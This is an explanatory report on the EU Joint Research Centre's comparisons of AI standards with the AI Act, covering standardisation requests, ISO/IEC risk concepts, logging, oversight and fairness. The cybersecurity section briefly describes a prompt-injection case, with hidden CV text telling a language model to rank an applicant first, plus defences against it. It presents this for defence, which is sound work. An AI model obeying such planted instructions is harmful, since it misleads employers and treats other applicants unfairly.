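# Joint Research Centre analyses of harmonised standards for the EU AI Act

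## How technical standards support the AI Act, and the JRC's role

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is the European Commission's in-house science and knowledge service. Its researchers have compared technical standards for artificial intelligence with the AI Act, the EU law on artificial intelligence, which has been in force since 1 August 2024. Their two most important texts concern whether a provider that follows a given standard would meet the AI Act. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, May 2023) examined the standards that the responsible European committee was considering and assessed how far they covered the requirements of the law, then still a draft. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (Soler Garrido, de Nigris and colleagues, October 2024) described the properties that the finished standards would need.

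The AI Act sets detailed requirements for high-risk AI systems because they could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. Software that ranks job applicants is a typical example. The provider is the company or body that develops such a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Article 15 requires the provider to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't specify a number or a test. The Act leaves such details to standards.

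### From legal requirement to presumption of conformity

This division of labour dates from the "New Approach" of 1985, as the European Commission explained in its reply to an inquiry that the European Ombudsman opened in September 2025. Under that approach, EU legislation sets only essential requirements, meaning the results a product must achieve. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support an EU law, supply the technical detail. Werry, Ridgway and colleagues give children's high chairs as an example in *EU Standardization Supporting the Artificial Intelligence Act*. The AI Act treats AI systems as products in the same way, but it also covers the protection of fundamental rights, which standards for high chairs do not have to address.

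Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set out the essential requirements for high-risk systems. To obtain standards for these requirements, the Commission adopts a standardisation request, a formal decision asking European standards bodies to write specified standards. The bodies may decline the request. For AI, the Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC, two private-law organisations whose members are the national standards bodies.

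CEN and CENELEC draft the standards through their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. Experts from companies, universities and civil society join through their national standards bodies and work by consensus. A finished draft goes out for public enquiry, then to a formal vote of the national members, and then to ratification. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers, explain the law and comment on drafts, but they do not vote or write the text.

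Outsiders see little of the drafting. CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents within the cooperating bodies, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another's affiliations. In November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Because the drafting is closed, the JRC's published comparisons are also useful to people outside the committee, who can use them to see where its plans diverged from the law.

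When CEN and CENELEC deliver a standard, the Commission assesses it against the request and the law. For this assessment, each harmonised standard must include an "Annex Z", which matches its clauses to provisions of the Act and identifies any relevant requirements it leaves uncovered. If the assessment is favourable, the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal of the EU. This citation gives the standard its legal effect. The first citation under the AI Act came only in October 2026, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported. The European Parliament or a member state may still object to a cited standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

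A provider that follows a cited standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, meaning it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission, in its published answers on AI standards, describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because public authorities can still challenge conformity but must disprove it. The presumption is limited to the requirements the standard covers, so a provider that follows a cited standard on logging gains no protection against a complaint about biased training data.

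Standards are voluntary. *Standardisation work in support of AI Act*, a set of slides by André from 2024, calls them "one way to comply". A provider that does not use them must meet the same requirements by working out its own technical solutions and showing that they are sufficient. Annex IV of the Act requires the provider to describe those solutions in detail in the technical documentation. Under Article 43, as adopted in 2024, providers of some biometric systems may assess their own systems only if they have applied harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, they must use an outside assessment body.

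In practice this freedom may be of limited use. Bertuzzi (2025), in *There's no plan B over AI Act's standards, EU Commission official says*, quoted a Commission official to that effect in November 2025. Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" as a substitute for standards. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any at that stage, but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. A large company can probably afford to design and defend its own method of compliance, but the absence of a cited standard is a more serious problem for a small one.

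### The first request and its ten subjects

The European Commission circulated its *Draft Standardisation Request* in December 2022, well before the Act became law. The contact point was a unit of DG CNECT, the Commission department for digital policy. The Commission adopted the final version, Implementing Decision C(2023)3215, on 22 May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC accepted it. Catalogues such as iTeh Standards list the decision under its mandate number, *M/593*.

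The standards were originally due by 30 April 2025. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the requirements for most stand-alone high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026, which would have given the Commission about fifteen months to assess the standards and providers to adapt. The standards missed that deadline. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that legislators have since moved the start to December 2027 for those systems and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

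In June 2025 the Commission replaced the first request with a new one aligned to the final law, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). It kept the same ten subjects:

| Subject | Article | What the article is about |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | Finding and reducing risks throughout the system's life |
| Data governance and quality | 10 | The data that providers use to train, validate and test the system |
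| Record keeping | 12 | Automatic logging of events while the system runs |
| Transparency | 13 | Information for the organisations that use the system |
| Human oversight | 14 | People's ability to monitor the system and override it |
| Accuracy | 15 | How well the system performs its task |
| Robustness | 15 | Resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | Resistance to attacks on the system |
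| Quality management | 17 | The provider's documented policies and procedures for compliance |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | The check that a system meets the requirements before it goes on the market |

Article 15 accounts for three subjects on the list, and the Commission told CEN and CENELEC to keep the resulting standards coherent with one another. Article 11, on technical documentation, has no entry of its own; the two bodies are to cover it in the other standards, especially the one on quality management. Quality management concerns the provider's organisation and conformity assessment concerns the checking procedure, while the other subjects concern properties of the system or work done on a particular system.

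The Commission uses "accuracy" to mean a system's capability to perform the task for which its provider designed it. Statistical accuracy, such as the share of correct answers in a test, is only one possible measure of this capability.

The request covers high-risk systems but not the Act's separate obligations for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. However, as Soler Garrido and colleagues pointed out in the 2024 brief, a high-risk system may contain a general-purpose model, and the standards have to work for that system too.

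### Why an international standard has to be compared with the law

JTC 21 could build on the work of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which had already published standards and was developing more. Under the Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO, a European standard can refer to an international one, or the European bodies can adopt the international text whole. Finding and adopting such texts is part of JTC 21's job, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. An adopted standard keeps its number and gains the prefix "EN", for European standard. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) gives several examples, including EN ISO/IEC 22989 on AI terminology and EN ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management.

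Adopting existing international standards is attractive because writing a new one and getting a large committee to agree on it takes years, and companies that sell worldwide would rather follow one standard than two.

Adoption as a European standard and citation under the AI Act are separate steps that are easily confused. Werry and colleagues describe ISO/IEC 23894 as one of the "Harmonized Standards" that JTC 21 had already adopted, but at that point the Commission had not cited any standard under the Act. A provider that followed the European edition in full would therefore still have had no presumption of conformity.

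The Commission also could not close the gap simply by citing the adopted texts. ISO and IEC write for users worldwide and for their own purposes, so a standard may use the same terms as the AI Act with different meanings. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, seems to cover the same subject as Article 17, which requires a quality management system. The European Commission nevertheless ruled it unsuitable for that article, because the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in their concept of "risk" and in the purpose of the management system. Under the Act, risk means the probability of harm to people's health, safety and rights, combined with the severity of that harm. International AI standards, according to Soler Garrido and colleagues (2024), tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI. A company could therefore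 manage the risks to its own plans well without considering who is harmed when its system goes wrong.

The Commission addressed this concern in its 2025 request. CEN and CENELEC may base harmonised standards wholly or partly on ISO or IEC texts only if they can ensure compatibility with the Act's purpose and approach, including consistency with its definitions, objectives, requirements and obligations. André's slides show that the 2023 request already contained a similar reservation, which required the standards bodies to draw on international work without compromising full alignment with EU values.

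JRC researchers compared standards with the AI Act. In 2023, Soler Garrido and colleagues found that the international standards under consideration partly covered the draft Act and that planned European standards would address many of the remaining gaps. They pointed standards writers to other existing standards where they could, and in places recommended additions to the scope of future European standards.

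The JRC also worked with DG CNECT to monitor the drafting of the standards, and CEN and CENELEC gave its representatives the status of "European Institutional Stakeholder". JRC staff later helped the Commission review the drafts.

### Who wrote the analyses, and whose views they are

Josep Soler Garrido of the JRC is the first author of both texts, but neither is the work of the JRC alone. For the 2023 report, the online catalogue EconPapers lists a JRC affiliation for five of the eight authors: Soler Garrido, Delia Fano Yela, Cecilia Panigutti, Henrik Junklewitz and Ronan Hamon. It lists none for Tatjana Evas, Antoine-Alexandre André and Salvatore Scalzo.

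Other sources link all three to DG CNECT, the department that manages the standardisation request. According to the OECD speaker profile *Tatjana Evas*, Evas was a legal and policy officer there, helped draft the Commission's proposal for the AI Act and was responsible for its work on the supporting standards. The OECD's *Salvatore Scalzo* lists Scalzo in DG CNECT's AI policy unit. André signed the 2024 slides as a member of unit A2, which had been the contact point for the draft request.

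EconPapers' entry for the 2024 brief lists Soler Garrido, Sarah de Nigris, Elias Bassani and Ignacio Sánchez at the JRC, and gives no affiliation for Evas, André or Thierry Boulangé. According to the AI Standards Hub's *Tatjana Evas*, Evas has since represented the AI Office, the part of DG CNECT that supervises the Act, as lead lawyer in both JTC 21 and its international counterpart, SC 42.

The abstract of the 2023 report describes it as an "independent expert-based analysis". That is fair if it means independent of CEN and CENELEC, whose plans the report assessed, but harder to accept if it means independent of the Commission. The JRC is part of the Commission, one co-author had helped write the legal proposal against which the plans were assessed, and the report is dated 17 May 2023, five days before the Commission adopted its standardisation request. These ties don't make the report's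 comparisons wrong. People who drafted a law are well placed to say what it was meant to require, which is presumably what the standards writers wanted to know. But the report is not an outside check on the Commission's own reading of the Act.

The JRC's reports are not Commission policy, despite its closeness to the Commission. The 2024 brief ends with a disclaimer that its views are "purely those of the authors" and do not necessarily reflect an official position. The Commission states its official positions elsewhere, such as in the standardisation request, its replies to the Ombudsman and its decisions on citation.

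The European Commission has drawn on the JRC's work in forming its positions on standards. In December 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, asked whether JTC 21's reliance on ISO standards was a concern. The Commission (2025) replied the following month by pointing to JRC reports, which it said had identified important elements where international work was not aligned with the Act. It also drew on JRC work for its position on ISO/IEC 42001. Soler Garrido and colleagues wrote in October 2024 that the standard's objectives and approach did not match the Act's. This was their own expert opinion, and a standards committee was free to disagree. The Commission's ruling that the standard is unsuitable for Article 17 carries more weight, because the Commission also decides which standards to cite.

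## JRC comparisons of existing standards with the draft Act, 2021 to 2023

The JRC began comparing AI standards with the AI Act in 2021, the year the Commission proposed the law. Nativi and De Nigris (2021), in *AI Watch*, surveyed about 140 standards and related documents from ISO, IEC, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the European telecommunications body ETSI, and the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union. They then selected the documents that seemed significant for the Act and matched them to its draft requirements.

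In a second, closer analysis, the researchers condensed eight requirements into short structured versions, each with a list of keywords, and scored standards against them. An "operationalisation" score measured how far a standard would help put a requirement into practice, and a broader "suitability" index combined that score with other qualities. This stage covered only the work of the ISO/IEC committee on AI and an ETSI group on AI security. Full IEEE texts were not available, and the researchers left out biometrics, although many ISO standards on it already existed.

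The mapping produced a short list of promising standards and a preliminary list of gaps. The list of gaps later grew because JTC 21's strategic advisory group applied stricter criteria. The group excluded technical reports, which contain no binding provisions, and early drafts that might not be ready before the law took effect. By January 2023, JRC researchers were especially interested in mature standards on transparency, bias, human oversight and robustness.

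### The January 2023 study of IEEE documents

In the report *AI Watch*, Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) searched eight IEEE documents for material to fill these gaps. IEEE was a less obvious source than ISO and IEC, whose texts CEN and CENELEC can easily adopt under existing agreements. IEEE gave the researchers access to the documents, most of which were unfinished or unpublished.

Two JRC experts read each document separately, filled in the same questionnaire and then met to agree on a joint assessment. They rated general qualities such as maturity, level of detail and ease of checking compliance. They also scored each document from 0 to 1 on every relevant article of the draft Act. The score approximated the breadth of coverage multiplied by its depth. A document that covered all of an article at half the ideal depth would score 0.5, as would one that covered half of the article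 in full depth. A standards writer would need to do quite different work on those two documents, so the written comments are more useful than the scores. Other experts then compared the most relevant documents with ISO/IEC work.

| IEEE document | Where it could help | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| P7003, a draft on algorithmic bias | Bias, where comparable ISO/IEC work was much less advanced | European standards writers would need to find a way to use IEEE material |
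| P7001, a draft on transparency | Human oversight; record keeping, including logs of a system's decisions and internal states | The highest levels of transparency might require experimental methods |
| 7000, on ethical concerns in system design | Risk management | It mainly covers early design and development, not later operation |
| Three sets of certification criteria, on accountability, transparency and bias | Methods for checking compliance | They were a possible basis for future methods, not a finished solution |

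The remaining two documents, on human well-being and on evaluating deep learning, did not feature in the main recommendations.

Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, drew a more negative conclusion from the same study. They noted that all eight documents had middling or poor ratings for "maturity and level of detail". They also pointed out that P7001 defines five measurable tiers of transparency but doesn't link them to a risk assessment, so a provider has little guidance on which tier its system needs. These criticisms are compatible with the JRC's more positive account. For example, the reviewers described IEEE 7000 as mature and already in use but wanted more detail on risks specific to AI, such as those from training data.

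A provider that follows IEEE 7000 consults the people concerned, identifies ethical values and translates them into product requirements. The JRC reviewers liked this focus on the product, which they contrasted with the ISO/IEC standards they had reviewed. However, the process can accommodate different sets of values, so a provider could correctly follow even a more detailed version and still give too little weight to the fundamental rights that the Act protects.

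### The May 2023 analysis of JTC 21's plans

According to Werry and colleagues, JTC 21 proposed a road map for AI standards in January 2023. The May 2023 analysis by Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues assessed the standards the committee was considering, including European standards it had only planned. All five of the analysis's JRC authors had worked on the IEEE study, and they again relied on expert judgement. The catalogue entry for the May analysis lists all ten subjects of the Commission's request as keywords, including conformity assessment, which the IEEE study had left out.

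The analysis compared unfinished standards with a draft of the Act. The Commission had published its proposal in April 2021 and the Council had agreed its position in December 2022, but according to André, Parliament voted on its own position on 14 June 2023, four weeks after the analysis appeared. Political agreement on the Act followed in December, the same month that ISO and IEC published the final version of ISO/IEC 42001, one of the main standards under review. The findings therefore need to be checked against the final texts before they are applied to them.

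The advice came early enough to be useful. In January, Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues had expected the standards bodies to have four months to submit a work programme after the request was adopted. The May analysis appeared just before that period began.

The overall finding was fairly encouraging, since existing standards partly covered the draft Act's requirements and planned European standards were due to fill many of the gaps. But the committee had not yet written those standards, so the JRC could judge only whether a plan addressed the right subject, not whether the finished text would be good enough or arrive on time.

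The draft Act made record keeping mandatory, but Werry and colleagues report that the JRC found ISO/IEC 42001 covered logging and record keeping only to a limited extent and treated both as optional controls. An organisation could therefore follow the standard and decide that its system didn't need logs. The JRC expected further requirements from new standards, such as a planned JTC 21 document on AI trustworthiness, whose outline included record keeping and traceability.

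The IEEE study had already suggested that IEEE material on logging and bias could go into a planned JTC 21 standard on trustworthiness, apparently the same project. Combining these subjects in one document would have spared providers from piecing together several overlapping standards. It also meant that a delay or dispute over that document could hold up several subjects at once.

No dedicated standard for technical documentation existed or was planned. Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues (2024), in *AI Cards*, attributed this to the Commission's draft request and proposed a documentation format to help fill the gap. They cited the May 2023 analysis on this point, and Cecilia Panigutti co-wrote both texts.

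Their paper also summarises the JRC's findings on risk management, where the mismatch was most serious. The May 2023 analysis examined ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risk, and found both insufficient for Article 9 of the draft Act, mainly because of their concept of risk.

### Risk to the organisation and risk to people

ISO/IEC 23894 is written for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) outlines a process in which an organisation first defines the context and its criteria for judging risk, then identifies, analyses and evaluates the risks. The organisation then chooses how to treat them, monitors the results and keeps records. None of these steps conflicts with the AI Act.

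The AI Act is concerned with harm to people, whereas the ISO approach defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, normally the organisation's own, and that effect can be good or bad. ISO 31000, the general ISO standard on risk management, correspondingly defines risk management as "coordinated activities to direct and control an organisation with regard to risk" (quoted in Schuett, 2022, *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*).

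An invented example shows how much the two approaches can differ. A company sells a tool that screens job applications, and an employer uses it to fill 200 vacancies. Groups A and B each include 1,000 qualified applicants. The tool wrongly rejects 100 of them (10%) in group A and 250 (25%) in group B. The employer still fills every vacancy from the 1,650 qualified applicants who remain.

A provider that considers only its own objectives may see no serious problem, because the tool works as advertised and the customer is satisfied. It might worry about lawsuits or bad publicity, but it would then be treating the rejections as a risk to itself. That risk is small if nobody is likely to discover the pattern, and applicants rarely know how the tool treated other people. The provider could also insure itself against discrimination claims, which would reduce its own risk without helping the rejected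 applicants.

Under the Act, the provider must first consider the harm to applicants. A qualified person in group B is two and a half times as likely to be wrongly rejected as one in group A. If the tool had the same error rate for both groups, 150 more people in group B would have stayed in the running. They lost a fair chance at a job, possibly through discrimination, even though the employer filled its vacancies. The provider must assess and reduce this harm, even if the harm costs the company nothing. The Act doesn't automatically rule out the tool, because it allows a remaining risk that is acceptable.

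Under ISO/IEC 23894, an organisation is free to make fair treatment of applicants one of its objectives, and a provider that did so would look for the disparity and find it. This is a reasonable defence of the standard as a management tool, but a much weaker argument for giving it legal effect, because two providers could both follow it while only one checked for discrimination. *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (CEN/CENELEC, 2024) states that organisations can customise the guidance to their own context. Because the document contains guidance rather than requirements, an inspector would also struggle to show that a provider had failed to comply with it.

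According to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025), ISO and IEC guidelines prohibit standards from addressing legal compliance, to avoid creating barriers to trade. This mismatch therefore does not mean that ISO and IEC did poor work. The draft Act was also unclear in places. In 2022 Schuett recommended clarifying that Article 9 was meant to reduce risks to individuals, groups and society, "not just risks to the provider". Schuett also wanted the Act or its standards to give more detail on how providers should organise risk management internally, which is a strength of the ISO approach. Golpayegani and colleagues used both ISO/IEC standards to work out what a provider should document, but noted that they would have to update the result once harmonised standards appeared.

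European standards writers could therefore keep much of the ISO process but apply it to different risks. According to the IEEE study, JTC 21 was already planning work on a catalogue of AI risks and on risk management. The committee later drafted a separate standard, prEN 18228, which iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as supporting the AI Act.

### How much risk is acceptable

Even a standard with the right concept of risk would leave the provider of the recruitment tool with the difficult decision of how large a disparity to accept. Pouget and Zuhdi found that ISO/IEC 23894 and similar standards require organisations to set criteria for acceptable risk but give no meaningful guidance on how to do so. Standards writers at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to set thresholds for fundamental rights because they felt they had neither the expertise nor the authority. Consumer and digital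 rights groups agreed that such decisions belong in the democratic process.

Pouget and Zuhdi suggested that the Commission provide the guidance itself. It could decide, for example, that a consistent 20% disparity in scores between protected groups would require further investigation of a system for job evaluations. The invented tool accepts 90% of qualified applicants in group A and 75% in group B. The difference is 15 percentage points, or about 17% in relative terms, and neither figure would require investigation under a similar threshold. But the rate of wrongful rejection is 150% higher in group B, which is far above the threshold, so a useful standard would have to specify the measure as well as the number.

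Comparing texts can show that a standard lacks such a measure, but not whether providers that follow the standard build safer systems. Suppose a standard required the provider to compare rejection rates between groups. JRC experts could confirm that this matched the Act, but the provider might still test the tool on unrepresentative applications, or correct the disparity in the test and see it return when a different employer used the tool. To find out whether the standard made systems safer, researchers would need to compare the harm real systems caused with and without it. The JRC's three reports did not attempt this, and there was little past experience to draw on. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) pointed out that the EU had never before used harmonised standards to attest to compliance with fundamental rights.

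## The October 2024 policy brief on what the standards should contain

The JRC published *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* on 24 October 2024, almost three months after the Act entered into force, so its researchers no longer had to work from a draft law. The standards, however, were running late. Soler Garrido and colleagues reported that drafting had gone more slowly than participants had expected, partly because committee members often struggled to agree on which new documents they needed and what each should cover.

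JTC 21 had by then listed 37 activities in support of the Act. About two thirds of its work items built on international standards or involved joint work with ISO and IEC, according to *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), a study of how AI companies expect to cope with the new rules. However, JTC 21 declined joint development of two of the most important documents, the standards on risk management and on trustworthiness, because of the "specificities of the European context", according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024).

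The refusal makes sense given the JRC's earlier finding that ISO and the Act differ on whose risks matter. In a joint project, JTC 21 would have had to negotiate the definition of risk with countries that have no law like the Act. JTC 21 kept working with ISO and IEC on less contentious subjects, such as logging.

The brief starts from the final Act and the Commission's request. It describes six properties that the finished standards should have, followed by a table of priorities for each of the ten requested subjects. It does not assess the 37 activities one by one. These expectations were not conditions set by the Commission, but JTC 21 had reason to take them seriously. The committee's August 2024 dashboard, which ETUC attached to its newsletter, includes a note that the work on accuracy thresholds needed "alignment on scope/depth" with the Commission and the JRC.

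### The six properties

Standards should be tailored to the objectives of the Act, which means putting risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights ahead of the provider's aims. This applies to every subject, not only risk management. On data, Soler Garrido and colleagues want providers to address the specific risks of their system. A standard would not meet this aim if the provider of a recruitment tool could follow it by checking only whether its data made the tool more profitable.

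Standards should also be oriented to AI systems and products. This concerns what the provider examines rather than whom it protects. If a standard covered only the organisation, a company could comply by having an ethics board, a fairness policy and annual staff training, all meant to protect job applicants, and still sell a hiring tool that nobody had tested. The brief calls for requirements that follow the product from the first idea, when a provider can already spot some risks, to monitoring and updates after the sale.

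The next property is that standards should be sufficiently prescriptive and clear, because a document that contains only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*). (The dashboard lists Piercosma Bisconti as editor of JTC 21's trustworthiness framework.) Changing "should" to "shall" throughout a guidance document would not be enough, because the resulting requirements could still be too abstract. For example, "The provider shall ensure appropriate accuracy" only repeats Article 15. The brief warns that many such abstract requirements would be "highly counterproductive".

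Standards should apply across sectors and systems, since the Act sets the same basic requirements for a tool that sorts job applications and one that helps diagnose disease. The ISO/IEC 24029 series on robustness, which JTC 21 was considering, could fall short because it concerns neural networks, and the committee had yet to clarify whether it needed another part for other kinds of AI. A provider using a different technique might find little in the series that applied to its tool. The brief allows for additional requirements for particular sectors or types of system, such as computer vision. It also calls for guidance to help providers apply the general requirements to their own products.

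Alignment with the state of the art matters because techniques now move quickly from research into products, and existing international standards did not cover many modern systems, including those based on generative AI. ISO and IEC were still updating two basic standards from 2022, on terminology and machine learning, to cover generative AI. The gap matters for high-risk systems that contain general-purpose models, which the standards must also cover. If the recruitment tool ran on another company's language model, its provider probably couldn't inspect all the data behind that model, and so couldn't follow a standard that required documenting every training example. A standard that covered only data the provider had collected itself would be easy to follow but miss most of what shaped the tool's behaviour.

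Finally, standards should be cohesive and complementary, because the requirements affect one another. Kilian and colleagues give the example of a provider that entrenches bias while improving a system's accuracy. Separate standards on accuracy and bias would fail if each ignored this trade-off or if their requirements were incompatible. Kilian and colleagues expected a few core standards to contain most of the general requirements and to refer to other documents for detail. JTC 21's planned trustworthiness framework was to be one of these core standards. It is listed under six of the ten subjects and was the only document planned for human oversight.

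### Setting rules for the provider's choice

A prescriptive standard is hard to apply across sectors, because the more exactly it prescribes a result, the fewer systems it suits. Bisconti and Galisai point out that a rate of missed cases acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis.

Six of the ten entries in the brief's table deal with this problem in much the same way. In them, Soler Garrido and colleagues accept that a standard cannot, or need not, prescribe the same metric or measure for every system. They want it instead to regulate the provider's choice by stating the criteria for choosing a metric, threshold or safeguard, how to test that choice, and what evidence to keep.

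**Accuracy.** The invented recruitment tool from the previous section shows why the choice of metric matters. It wrongly rejected 100 of 1,000 qualified applicants in group A and 250 of 1,000 in group B. Suppose another 8,000 applicants were unqualified and the tool correctly rejected 7,600 of them. It then made the right decision for 9,250 of 10,000 people, an accuracy of 92.5%. But rejecting everyone would already give an accuracy of 80%, and the overall figure does not show that the tool wrongly rejected a quarter of the qualified applicants in group B.

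The brief's authors want standards to ensure that the chosen metrics and thresholds are "demonstrably appropriate and effective" for the purposes of the Act. Applied to a recruitment tool, an illustrative clause could read:

> Before the final test, the provider shall choose metrics that measure wrongful rejection and wrongful acceptance of applicants. It shall set a threshold for each metric and record why it is appropriate to the risks to applicants. The provider shall test the system on applications that represent its intended use and that the provider did not use for training. It shall report the results for each group at risk of discrimination, with the number of applicants and the margin of error. If a result misses its threshold, the provider shall correct the system and repeat the test before placing it on the market.

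The clause contains no accuracy figure, but an inspector could check whether the provider had done each of these things. The provider could no longer report only the 92.5%. The margin of error matters too. With 1,000 qualified applicants in each group, it is only two or three percentage points, so the disparity is clear. If the provider had tested only 40 from each group and the tool had wrongly rejected four from one and ten from the other, the rates would be the same, but the margins would be roughly 9 and 13 points and the difference could be chance.

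The clause's weakness is that a provider could set a threshold of 30% for wrongful rejection, write a plausible justification and pass. An assessor could dispute the justification, but the standard would contain no number to support the objection.

**Logging.** A standard can't list every event that every system must record, partly because systems differ in how much data they produce and how much they can store. Soler Garrido and colleagues suggest a common minimum that includes times, versions, users' actions and decisions, and some information about the machine-learning model. Beyond that, the provider should draw up a logging plan, using the standard's criteria to choose which events to record, and then test and document the plan.

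For the recruitment tool, the log would probably need to include at least the version that scored each applicant and whether a recruiter overrode the result. Without the version number, an investigator could not tell whether an update had caused the disparity between the groups. Other systems need to log more. Bisconti and Galisai write that the logs of a remote biometric identification system must show which thresholds it applied and who verified a match. But more logging isn't always better. A legal technology start-up told Kilian and colleagues that it struggled to reconcile logging requirements with lawyers' duty of professional secrecy, which differs between member states.

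**Human oversight.** Possible measures include explanations of a system's outputs, better interfaces and staff training. A recruiter may have time to review each rejection, but nobody can approve every decision of a financial algorithm that acts faster than a human can react. According to the brief, the standard should therefore set out how a provider selects oversight measures, puts them in place and tests, with human participants where necessary, whether they prevent or reduce harm.

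The testing requirement is the most valuable part of this advice, because a provider can easily add an override button and document it without checking that it works in practice. To check, the provider could give recruiters a batch of results that includes 50 known wrongful rejections. If the recruiters corrected only five, their oversight would be largely ineffective even though they could override the system.

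**Cybersecurity.** Ordinary security controls, such as those in the ISO/IEC 27000 family of standards, can protect the computers an AI system runs on. They do less against attacks specific to AI, such as planting misleading examples in the training data, tampering with the model, crafting inputs that fool it, or extracting confidential information from it. New attacks appear constantly, so the brief recommends that standards require a security risk assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. The standards should also set security objectives, mainly for the whole system, and explain how to test whether they are met.

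The reason for focusing on the whole system comes from the JRC's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), a report on the draft law. Four of its six authors later co-wrote the brief. The report argues that the Act's cybersecurity requirement applies to AI systems, of which a model is only one component. Methods for securing models have limits, but a provider may still be able to comply by reducing the risk elsewhere in the system. For example, an applicant might hide text in a CV that tells a language model to rank them first. If the provider can't reliably make the model ignore such instructions, it can remove hidden text before the model reads the CV and have a recruiter check unusual rankings.

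The JRC report also concluded that some high-risk systems using emerging AI technologies might be unable to meet the cybersecurity requirement. The brief does not repeat this warning, but it matters to standards writers because a provider that follows a sound procedure may still have to conclude that its product is not secure enough to sell. The standard should allow for that outcome.

The advice on the remaining six subjects is similar in spirit:

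| Subject | What the standard should set out | Existing material it could use |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Processes, outcomes and criteria, including tests of whether safeguards work | Standards for other EU product safety laws |
| Data governance and quality | Criteria for choosing data quality metrics, and evidence that the choices suit the system's risks | ISO/IEC work, which leaves several aspects uncovered |
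| Transparency | The scope and structure of the information, and criteria for making it understandable to its audience | A forthcoming ISO/IEC transparency taxonomy, if it covers risks to individuals and society |
| Robustness | Criteria for choosing safeguards, and the conditions for testing them | ISO/IEC work on certain types of system |
| Quality management | Procedures for the whole life of the product, including monitoring after sale | Standards for other EU product safety laws and some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 |
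| Conformity assessment | How to carry out the assessment, and what skills the assessors need | ISO's general standards on conformity assessment |

### Whether standards can certify respect for fundamental rights

Gornet and Maxwell argue in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that compliance with fundamental rights cannot be certified against a technical standard, although the whole system rests on the premise that it can. A standard can specify what temperature a component must withstand, and a laboratory can test whether it does. They argue that whether someone's rights have been violated depends heavily on context and is for a court to decide.

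Fairness is their main example. It has many mathematical definitions, and a system often can't satisfy all of them at once. COMPAS, a program used in the United States to predict whether offenders would commit further crimes, was fair by one measure, but critics said it penalised African Americans by another. Similarly, the recruitment tool's provider could reduce wrongful rejections in group B by lowering that group's passing score, but the tool would then treat applicants with the same score differently depending on their group. Choosing between these ideas of fairness is a moral and legal decision, even if a standard presents it as a formula.

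Gornet and Maxwell conclude that standards should not choose a definition of fairness for a given use, set an acceptable level of unfairness or settle the trade-off between fairness and performance. A threshold for fairness would amount to a permitted level of discrimination. They also worry that companies would publish whichever measure made their product look best. Manufacturers use the CE mark to declare that a product meets EU rules, and Gornet and Maxwell worry that the public would take it as proof that the system respects people's rights. Standards could still provide common definitions, methods of measurement and rules on disclosure.

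The brief answers part of this objection. It doesn't call for a universal fairness threshold, and Gornet and Maxwell would probably accept most of the procedures it recommends. A requirement to report several metrics for each group would also make it harder for a company to publish only the flattering one. The two texts conflict on one point. Soler Garrido and colleagues want standards to define the "criteria and priorities" that providers follow when they choose between accuracy metrics and thresholds. Gornet and Maxwell would keep some of these choices out of standards, such as whether a recruitment tool should give priority to avoiding wrongful rejections or to treating equal scores equally.

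The brief doesn't remove the problem of legal effect either. A provider that follows the procedure in a cited standard gains the presumption of conformity even if the procedure led it to choose a poor threshold. The presumption would not by itself defeat a rejected applicant's discrimination claim under other laws. Gornet and Maxwell are right that a standard can't settle such a claim, but it could make the claim easier to decide, because the court would have the provider's test results for each group.

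### Ambiguity and cost for providers

Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 organisations, ranging from 5 to about 4,000 employees, including the AI developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. Many didn't know what evidence they would need, especially for bias and robustness. One manufacturer could document how it had developed its system but was unsure which methods of validating the system's performance would be acceptable.

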